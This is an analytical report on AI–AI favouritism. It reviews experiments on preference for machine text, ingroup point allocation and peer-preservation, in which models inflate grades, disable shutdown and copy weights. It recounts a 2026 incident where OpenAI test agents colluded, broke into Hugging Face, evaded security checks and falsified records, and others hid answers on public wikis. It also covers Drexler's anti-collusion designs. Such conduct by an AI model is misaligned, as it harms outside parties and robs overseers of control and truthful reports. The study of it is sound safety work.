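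## Do language models favour other AI systems over people?

If language models treated AI systems as a group they belong to, agents would need little persuasion to side with each other against people. They might also disadvantage people long before any conflict by choosing AI systems' work over human work. Researchers have tested for this favouritism by having models choose between human and machine writing, divide points between groups, and carry out tasks that would get another AI system shut down.

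Models favour AI in some of these experiments, but not necessarily out of loyalty. They may prefer a style of writing, copy how people treat insiders and outsiders, or play the part that an artificial scenario suggests. If they prefer a style, their choices should depend on the text and not on who wrote it. If they are copying people, they should show favouritism between any two groups, even when both consist of AI systems. If they are playing a part, the favouritism should weaken as the setting becomes more realistic. If they are loyal to AI systems, the favouritism should be clearest when the alternative is a human.

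### Human and machine prose

For *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They had five models write competing descriptions: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human advert to a list of facts, and each model wrote a new advert from that list and the product's title. For papers, the models wrote abstracts from the full text. For films, the models had only the title and year, so their summaries may have differed from the human ones in content as well as style.

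The same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. Each time, they chose between a human's description and a model's description of the same item, without being told who wrote either. Thirteen human research assistants, six for each type of item, made similar choices, also without knowing who wrote the descriptions.

| Item | Author of the machine text | Models chose the machine text | People chose the machine text |
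|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so the models' preference may partly be a response to better writing. Laurito and colleagues therefore count only the excess over the human rate as bias. That excess is very large for products, modest for papers, and absent for film summaries written by GPT-3.5.

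The human baseline is the weakest part of the study. It came from a small number of research assistants who weren't real buyers and who could answer "no preference". In the preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) kept those answers in the total when they calculated the human rate, but left out the models' invalid answers. Calculated this way, people chose GPT-3.5's abstracts 46 percent of the time, against an average of 58 percent for the eight models tested. Without the "no preference" answers, the human rate rises to 53 percent, which removes more than half of the gap. The same correction hardly affects the product result, where the human rate rises from 29 to 34 percent, against a model average of 67 percent.

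Another problem makes the models' preference look smaller than it is. Models often choose a text because of its position in the prompt. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this habit can't favour either author, but it pulls the result towards 50 percent. If position decides a share d of the choices, and the model picks the machine text in a share q of the rest, the observed rate is

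d/2 + (1 − d)q.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found that the position of the texts decided the model's choice on about 40 percent of the items in a typical run. At that share, an observed rate of 70 percent for the machine text means that the model chose it 83 percent of the time on the other items.

### A shared taste in writing

The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5's only 55 to 76 percent of the time. Both authors are AI systems, so if the models favoured AI authors as such, the rates should have been about the same. The difference has to come from the text. GPT-4's text may have been easier to recognise as machine-written, but a preference for the text itself is a simpler explanation.

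The models might instead be loyal to their own kind in a narrower sense, with each favouring its own writing. Żatuchin tested this with the equation

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + error,

where yᵢⱼ is how often model j chooses model i's text over the human text. The term μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how attractive model i's writing is to every model, and bⱼ is how much model j likes machine writing in general. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for its own work. Because all five models both wrote and chose, γ is simply the average rate for a model's own text minus the average rate for other models' text.

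For products, those averages were 78.8 and 77.5 percent, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. For all three combined, it was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. If the true preference were 5 points, the combined test would have detected it 97 percent of the time, so a large preference is unlikely. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the underlying data are public.

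Studies that Żatuchin reviews suggest that the shared taste comes at least partly from predictability and style. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to text they find unsurprising, whoever wrote it. A model's writing tends to be unsurprising to other models. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting two answers in the same style reduced a judge's preference for its own answer by a third to a half, so style accounts for much of the effect but perhaps not all. Chae and colleagues found that labels can matter too, since merely telling a judge that a text was its own changed the score.

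Some models show no such preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues, also in that review, tested 20 judges on pairs of texts of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. In Laurito and colleagues' preprint, the small model Qwen1.5-4B chose GPT-4's product descriptions 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance, possibly because it could not compare the texts.

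Sales language doesn't fully explain the preference for machine text. When a second prompt in the preprint no longer asked the writing model to make its advert attractive, the eight choosing models still picked GPT-4's adverts 83 percent of the time on average, the same as with the first prompt.

### Hiring and shopping

People can lose sales or jobs because a model prefers machine-written prose, even if that preference doesn't come from loyalty to other AI systems. A seller who writes an honest advert by hand could lose most of the customers who shop through an AI assistant to a seller whose identical product has a GPT-4 description. Job applicants could face the same problem. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) describes how applicants increasingly polish their CVs with AI tools while employers screen them with similar tools.

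*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with a large set of CVs. According to FeedBagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones*, which summarises the paper's February 2026 version, models preferred CVs they had written to those by people or other models, with a bias of 67 to 82 percent. In simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. A 10 percent chance would rise to between 12 and 16 percent.

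Models' preference for CVs they wrote themselves seems to conflict with Żatuchin's finding, but Żatuchin's data cover different kinds of text and no model released after 2024. Some models may favour their own writing in some tasks. If each model prefers its own style, applicants have to guess which model the employer uses, whereas any good writing assistant will do if models all prefer the same style.

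Small advantages can also accumulate. If an application has to pass three automated screens, and machine-written prose raises the chance of passing each by 23 percent, the chance of passing all three rises by 86 percent.

Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on taking part in the market. The burden falls on people who write for themselves, since anyone who can pay for a model can avoid the bias. The bias would disadvantage humans in general if AI agents traded on their own account and their owners kept the best models to themselves. The researchers describe that scenario as speculative.

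An employer or buyer could reduce the problem without changing the model. In the product experiment, GPT-4 turned each human advert into a plain list of facts, and the other models wrote their adverts from that list. A shopping assistant could do the same to every advert and compare only the lists. This wouldn't work as well when the buyer or employer also wants to judge the writing, as with a novel or an application for a job in public relations.

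### Dividing points between groups

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, told the models who was human, which the writing experiments had not done. (This isn't the team that wrote about closed loops and Moltbook.) Wang and Gu's team adapted a classic social psychology experiment in which people in meaningless groups give more to members of their own group than to outsiders.

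The researchers ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, and got nothing itself. The seventh option split the points evenly. When one recipient came from each group, lower-numbered options favoured the one from the agent's own group. In the simplest of three versions, the seventh option gave each recipient 12 points, and each step down from it moved one point from the outsider to the insider.

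When both groups were AI agents, the average choice in that version was option 4.17, which gave the insider about 15 points and the outsider about 9. When the researchers told the agents that everybody in the other group was human, the average was 6.72, and both recipients got about 12. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. The other two versions showed the same pattern, even though in one of them strong favouritism took more points from the outsider than it gave the insider.

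The agents discriminated against other AI agents but treated human outsiders better, although they gave them only an equal share. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the agents were loyal to AI systems, and it is the clearest case in these studies of models treating people better than AI systems.

The researchers then altered the agents' stored profiles or notes so that the agents would doubt that any real people were taking part, and the bias returned. In the simplest version, changing the profile lowered the average choice only slightly, to 6.38, but changing the notes lowered it to 3.05, which gave the insider about 16 points and the outsider about 8. The paper describes this as bias against humans. But the agents had just received reasons to believe that the "humans" were simulated, so they probably treated them as they had treated other AI agents.

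The agent's mistake would still harm a real person. An agent often can't check whether it is dealing with a person, and someone who can edit its notes may be able to remove its reason for being fair. No real people received points in this experiment, so it shows only how the agents acted on what they had been told.

The favouritism looks like imitation of people. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models, and some of those with further training, favoured their own group and disparaged others, much as people do. The base models must have learned this from their training text.

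Role-play probably contributed too. Wang and colleagues' prompt told each agent that it was a middle-school student at a boarding school, and one agent explained an extreme choice by saying it wanted to reward "my classmate in Group A". An agent playing a schoolchild is a poor test of whether AI systems favour one another. Its fairness to humans may have come from training to treat people well, or it may have guessed from the word "human" that the experiment was about bias.

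The design also can't fully separate loyalty to AI from loyalty to the agent's group, because whenever humans took part, they were all in the other group. Researchers could put people and AI systems in both groups, then have an agent divide points between a human in its own group and an AI in the other. The agent would favour the human if it were more loyal to its group, and the AI if it were more loyal to AI systems.

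### Protecting another AI from shutdown

The most striking evidence comes from experiments on whether a model will act to prevent another AI system from being shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour, which it calls peer-preservation, in all eight models tested. The researchers, from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses, set the tests in a fictional company called OpenBrain (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*).

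In some tests, the model graded another agent's work. Company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold, and the researchers made sure that the agent's real performance fell short. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, which describes the same scenario, gives the threshold as 80 for factual questions and either 80 or 90 for the other tasks. In other tests, the model managed files on a server that held the other agent's weights, which would be lost if the model did the job as instructed. Nobody told the model to protect the agent. It learned about its past dealings with the agent from a company file, its prompt or a memory summary.

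The models sometimes raised the other agent's score, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when told that people were monitoring them. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the other agent had a good record of cooperation, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 percent of trials. These rates are among the highest and aren't typical across models or tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly to do tasks that would lead to a shutdown, calling them "unethical" and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal.

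The researchers subtracted the score inflation that occurred when no shutdown was at stake, because a model may grade generously without trying to protect another agent. They also varied the relationship between the agents. Models protected cooperative agents more than uncooperative ones, but every model in the initial tests gave uncooperative ones some protection. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism more often when a peer was present, in 31 percent of trials compared with 1 percent without one.

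When a model hides a false grade or disables a shutdown that its operators ordered, it bypasses humans and resists at least one of their decisions. The comparison with no shutdown at stake makes it plausible that the model acted to prevent the shutdown. That is a narrower aim than taking control from people, and nothing in these results suggests that the model had the broader aim.

### A human colleague in the same position

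When Kahn wrote about the work in April 2026, the researchers had not yet studied whether models would do the same to save a person's job. If models would, loyalty to AI systems would be a poor explanation of their behaviour.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, compared how models treat AI agents and people. It kept the record of past cooperation the same but replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of misconduct did not differ significantly between the AI and human versions. A separate check found that in nearly every run the models had understood whether they were grading a person or an AI.

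This is good evidence against a large bias towards AI, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. If the behaviour occurs in about half of them, the difference between two sets of 50 runs has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The agent also had more to lose, because deleting its weights is permanent, while a person who loses a job can find another. A model that protects both equally may therefore still care more about people. The comparison also doesn't cover copying weights, because a human employee has none.

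The replication also reran the original experiments with five of the models. Protection again generally increased with the quality of the relationship, but the rates were less stable. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the published ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up. Changes to the model behind Google's service may explain this, and the 99.7 percent figure shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of Gemini.

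Potter and colleagues did not establish why models do this. Kahn lists several explanations from the paper, including role-play, patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. The harm explanation fits Claude Haiku 4.5's open objections. It also fits the human comparison well, because a model that has learned not to hurt others might extend this to colleagues of any kind. Imitation of human workplaces would fit too, since people write kind reviews of colleagues they like.

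It is harder to rule out that the models were role-playing. They read that they had a trusted partner, sometimes with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, and then learned that an honest report would get the partner shut down. In almost every story that begins this way, the hero saves the partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied weights when it ran in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, tools that companies use. But the company and the threatened agent were still fictional, so this mainly shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on unusual software.

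Earlier research by Google DeepMind, which Kahn also describes, found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not do this. That removes one possible cause, but the prompts could still have suggested a story for the models to follow.

The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* found that in 99 percent of the runs where the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. The misbehaviour was therefore seldom accidental, but a model playing the role of a loyal friend would write much the same thing. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more often and GPT-5.2 less often, which would be odd if all models shared a stable loyalty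 that careful thought brought out.

The behaviour matters for oversight whatever its cause, because companies increasingly have one agent review another's work. To check for it, a company could hide the consequences of a low score from the reviewing agent and remove any record of past cooperation. If the scores then fell, the company would know the earlier ones had been too generous. OpenAI's agents also helped their "peers" during the attack on Hugging Face, though that alone doesn't show they had the same motive as the models in these tests.

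Further training may not remove the tendency. The replication tested the small model OLMo-3-7B at three stages of its assistant training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct fell only slightly, from 16.3 to 15.1 percent. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, but the rate of behaving well only when monitored rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent. A developer who measured only weight copying would have thought that the training had mostly solved the problem.

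## What did OpenAI's test agents do when they found each other?

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to work together or to interact with an outside company. The incident is better evidence of how agents behave than most staged experiments because the agents had real tools and days to use them, and no researcher had given them a persona or added an agent designed to cause trouble.

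The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what three outside researchers found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought. OpenAI published its own account the same day, 26 August.

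### Tasks that could not be solved

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag, and OpenAI told the agents that no other method would count. But the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be exploited that way, which they had not intended.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) links the trouble to tasks that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. There were 198 of these among the 898 tasks, and they accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Each of them was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task.

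About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed that many other agents were using the same internal server to download software. It left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its chain of thought.

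Agents had left messages for each other before. In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed. In early July, heavy traffic from agents brought the server down, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. A new board appeared about a day after testing resumed. Since the old notes were gone, the habit more likely came from the model's weights. OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board was in use, and later found that training had reinforced this kind of improvised communication.

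### From a request for help to an attack

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce their flags without using the intended weakness. They could have submitted these and passed, but some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and came to believe that scoring would also include a check of their transcripts to see how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool the check they expected, and OpenAI says none of this improved their scores.

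Some agents became organisers. One of them, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

Agents searching for information about the scorer went to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs. On 10 July they requested access to private datasets there. A few requests succeeded, and others got no answer. Over the next three days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, evaded automated security checks and, in small tests, falsified the records of their own actions.

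After the first break-in worked, the share of agents on the board working on Hugging Face soon rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Early on 12 July, a large batch of agents stopped running, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents and label every motive each one expressed. These agents joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, around the hour when the most agents joined.

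| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The model labeled about 60 agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Roughly nine in ten were therefore mainly trying to pass their test. The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully, and they warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. Confusing one with the other wouldn't change the combined total, because both concern the test.

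None of the listed motives concerns people. The interest in infrastructure and credentials fits the instrumental argument. If that argument is right, agents should also lose interest in access that stops being useful, and there is some evidence of this. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it sent to look found no connection. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

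Within days, some agents drifted from their original task. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we’ve diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI reports that these agents began to seek access and information because they might be useful to the group, though the group was still trying to beat a test.

### Giving up a task for the group

Some agents risked their own success to help the others, running experiments that could crash their session or destroy their target so that the rest would learn something about the scorer. The agents recruiting volunteers looked for those with little time left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. One volunteer was allowed to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent had plenty of time left and hesitated, but eventually agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

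That agent's reasoning suggests the sacrifice didn't require much altruism. Many volunteers believed they had already seen the flag in a way that would disqualify them. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 2 percent chance of passing and expects its experiment to raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes and the others gain three in total, so it would volunteer even if it valued another agent's pass at a hundredth of its own.

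At least one agent held back when the risk to its own task looked too high. It had been the first to propose a way for finished agents to send back information about the scorer, but it removed its own version minutes before submitting its work.

Agents helped each other more consistently when doing so required little sacrifice. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding. OpenAI attributes this partly to training. It trains models to divide work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they extended the habit to agents they had no permission to contact. During one training run that contributed to the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply, while the overall rate changed little.

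Nearly all the agents were also instances of one model, which may have made cooperation easier. The board had no human members, so we can't tell whether the agents would have made the same sacrifices for a person.

### Asking each other for permission

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human to the hacking or cheating, or considered it. Between three and six agents, fewer than one in 200, considered alerting a human, and none did. One of them asked itself whether it could notify anyone and answered "No user." Another reasoned that reporting wasn't its task.

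The agents may have had no obvious way to report, but they didn't look for one. At least one discovered that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and it considered emailing a request for data. A future test could give agents a working way to contact a person and count how many use it when they find other agents breaking the rules.

Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead. After one saw a private key in the logs, it called for urgent containment. The agents also developed their own rules for approval, with messages such as HOLD, VETO and GO. Before replacing a file that another agent was responsible for, one agent checked how long a peer had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and went ahead only when nobody objected. Another gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan.

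OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions covered the test target and not an outside company. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent accepted this as permission. It wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead.

Many agents knew they were outside their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another carried on anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it." Conformity clearly played some part, although that agent cited the impossible task first.

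Agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about evading people. In the clearest examples, which were aimed at Hugging Face, agents gave harmful changes bland descriptions. OpenAI's technical report likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. This counts against a plot to deceive people, but an agent that defeats the monitoring software can escape human oversight without thinking about humans.

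People at OpenAI also missed chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the server this way, and the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company's system for monitoring chains of thought wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

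### A refusal and a veto

Some agents decided not to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one that recognised the activity as malicious, and OpenAI quotes others that left for similar reasons, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won’t." Another agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers.

The agent with email access considered writing to a researcher to ask politely for access to their private dataset, but worried that this might be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get around security. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first obeyed.

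In its reasoning, the first agent identified the agent that had vetoed the email as 38148C. An agent with the same name, apart from the capital letter, had found the Hugging Face credentials and gained the first access to the company's servers. If they were the same agent, it objected to sending a researcher a misleading email but not to breaking into a company. This looks more like an uneven set of rules than contempt for people. The models may have learned the rule against manipulating people more firmly than the rule against exceeding the limits of a task.

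The refusals show that contact could restrain agents as well as embolden them. The veto worked because of the first agent's willingness to take direction from a peer, which also made the GO message dangerous. But restraint was much less common. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined it.

### Limits of the investigation

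The 90 percent figure applies only to agents that had found the board, and most apparently never did. OpenAI did not release exactly how many agents it launched. If it launched 20,000, the 1,200 participants were 6 percent of them. The transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the board, so they can't show how many others met an impossible task and stopped. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to take part, and it gave some far more reasoning time than its customers' agents get.

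The researchers could read only a small part of the material themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the rest, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also allowed only 30 direct excerpts from chains of thought, so the researchers had to paraphrase the others. They say they noted anything important to their conclusions that OpenAI removed. They also acknowledge that some of their decisions about the text were affected by not wanting to discourage companies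 from inviting outside investigators.

Chains of thought can be incomplete, but there is some reason to think these were fairly candid. The agents worked hard to change the record of their actions, but the researchers found no attempts to falsify their reasoning. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read that reasoning, so they would have had little reason to keep a grudge against people out of it.

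### How alarming was it?

Early accounts played the incident down. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's findings a month later support Carreira's claim, but not the claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Agents often wrote that their actions were unauthorised, and very few stopped.

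OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from peers. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product set-up can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That is a large improvement if it holds up, though OpenAI has the most to gain from this result. A hundredfold cut would reduce 700 attackers to about seven, leaving each with far fewer peers to help it, but a single agent found the credentials that started the attack.

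OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Wijk and colleagues add that the agents, working as a group, reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore underestimate what they can do together.

It is less clear that contact gave the agents their motive. The agent that started the board was already looking for a way to cheat. In May, before there was much of a board, another agent had tried a login credential it found online to search Hugging Face for a missing file. The agents seem to have had the disposition already, while contact gave them skills, encouragement and a substitute for permission. To separate the effect of contact from that of disposition, OpenAI could run the same unsolvable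 tasks with agents that really are isolated and count how many attack an outside company.

In the published messages and reasoning, no agent says that humans are unnecessary. But Wijk and colleagues did not report looking for that view. Their 12 searches of the transcripts included ones for deceiving people and for alerting them, but none for opinions about people.

The agents bypassed humans. OpenAI had explicitly limited them to one target, which implied that they should ask before going beyond it, and many of the agents acknowledged that they had no authority to go further. Nobody had told them to ask before leaving the test environment, because OpenAI believed they couldn't leave it, so the case doesn't meet the strictest test of bypassing.

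The evidence that the agents opposed humans is much weaker. They harmed a company and resisted its defences, but their reasoning was about the scorer, and the behaviour was concentrated in tasks that no model could solve. If they had wanted to weaken human control for its own sake, agents with solvable tasks should have joined more often. The least certain period is the week from 13 to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Agents opposed to human control might take over the computers that run AI systems, and the outside researchers did not have the transcripts from that week.

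### The German wiki

Some of OpenAI's agents had already gathered on a public website. According to Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?*, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found DSE Wiki, a nearly dormant German site for programmers, in late August while searching for agents operating outside their authorised environments. They and their colleagues have counted about 18,000 posts by agents over six weeks, most of them on this wiki. In software developer Simon Willison's timeline, the agents began posting links there on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June.

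The agents apparently had to answer web-search questions under time pressure. Many received the same questions, so they left each other answers. As in the July incident, they were cheating on a test, and they did it by writing to a site they should only have been able to read.

About half the accounts had names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose a name. The more informative server logs linked much of the activity to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other companies use. The researchers also found that visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI began reading the pages on 21 June, a day before the main wave of posts stopped.

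OpenAI at first said it couldn't respond meaningfully because the researchers had not shown it their report before publication. It also said the wiki had no connection with the Hugging Face incident. It has since acknowledged the German wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), so the attribution no longer depends on names and logs.

Unlike the agents on OpenAI's server, those on the wiki had a person working against them. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the site's administrator took the posts for spam and deleted about 100 pages a day, while the agents created about 400. When agents noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Nine times, they replaced the wiki's front page with their own list of links and the administrator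 restored it.

The agents repeatedly undid a human's decisions, which is closer to opposition than anything on the July message board. But they may not have known a human was involved. One agent's warning to the others described a "cleanup/deletion sweep" and didn't mention a person. The agents were also protecting answers to a test, a much narrower aim than removing anyone from control.

Other posts are harder to explain away. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had shared tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors, and Eastern Eye mentioned messages about staying in contact after a shutdown. These messages suggest more thought about human oversight than Wijk and colleagues found in the July transcripts. However, neither outlet reported how many such messages there were, and the public can't see the reasoning behind them because only OpenAI has the chains of thought.

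Fortune (2026) reported more sites on 9 September, and a day later Axios described a group of volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and much of the activity still lacks independent confirmation. For most of the new sites, the volunteers can read what the agents wrote but don't know which company was running them. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

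## Would AI systems act together against people?

Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same model, worked for the same company and faced the same kind of test. Most AI systems have much less in common. They belong to rival companies and governments, which often have conflicting interests. An airline's agent looking for a high fare and a traveller's agent looking for a low one have no obvious reason to join forces against the people they work for. Developers also train their models differently and can use some models to check others.

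### Setting AI systems to check each other

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his books on nanotechnology, thinks it is a mistake to imagine all AI systems on one side and people on the other. He set out his reasons in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and restates them in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. The argument covers systems far more capable than people:

1. People want answers and plans from such systems but can't trust any one of them to be honest.
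2. They can have several systems compete to propose answers, and several others compete to find faults in them.
3. A deceptive answer then gets through only if the systems that could expose it stay quiet.
4. Whether they stay quiet depends on their circumstances, which the designers largely control.
5. So designers can create circumstances in which collusion would probably fail, and use the systems without trusting any of them.

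Drexler lists six such circumstances.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| Defectors | The scheme can survive a few | One is enough to ruin it |
| Similarity | The systems share a history and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Communication | Any two can exchange information freely | Information passes only through limited channels |
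| Decisions | They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decides once and sees little |
| Knowledge | All of them know these facts | They don't know them |

For example, a bank might ask three models for a plan to protect its network and reward four others for finding flaws in the plans. No model would remember earlier rounds or be able to message the others. Bank staff would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, and other systems would monitor the work and report to staff. Drexler expects developers to favour arrangements like this anyway, because competing proposals and varied critics should produce better answers.

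The first two conditions only work together. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of being willing to join a scheme, independently of the others. If the scheme needs all five critics in a group, the chance that they are all willing is 1 in 100,000. But if it needs any three systems, the chance that enough are willing is under 1 percent in a group of five and 89 percent in a group of 50. Adding systems therefore makes collusion harder only when a few defectors can stop it. A few defectors may be able to do so when critics are checking a plan, since one valid objection may be enough. They are less likely to stop a break-in at an outside company, which can go ahead even if many agents refuse.

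Critics reply that if 20 very capable systems would all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way, perhaps one no human designer had thought of. Drexler answers that his argument doesn't depend on the systems having limited intelligence, and that dismissing promising approaches requires "something like a theorem". The critics haven't shown that collusion is inevitable, but a designer who relies on Drexler's approach needs more than the lack of a proof that it fails. Tests on today's models can't show what far more capable ones would come up with.

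In practice, companies have reasons to create the conditions that make collusion easier, since long memories and shared channels make agents more useful. Limits on communication can also fail by accident, as they did at OpenAI in July. An AI critic may also be lenient without colluding, since some models inflate another AI's grade when a low grade would get that AI shut down.

### Why copies might cooperate

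The similarity condition is hardest to meet when a company runs many instances of one model. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game, shows why this matters. Suppose agents A and B have broken a rule together. An operator questions each once, separately, and rewards an agent for reporting the other. The numbers show how much each agent values the result.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
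| A stays silent | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A reports | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

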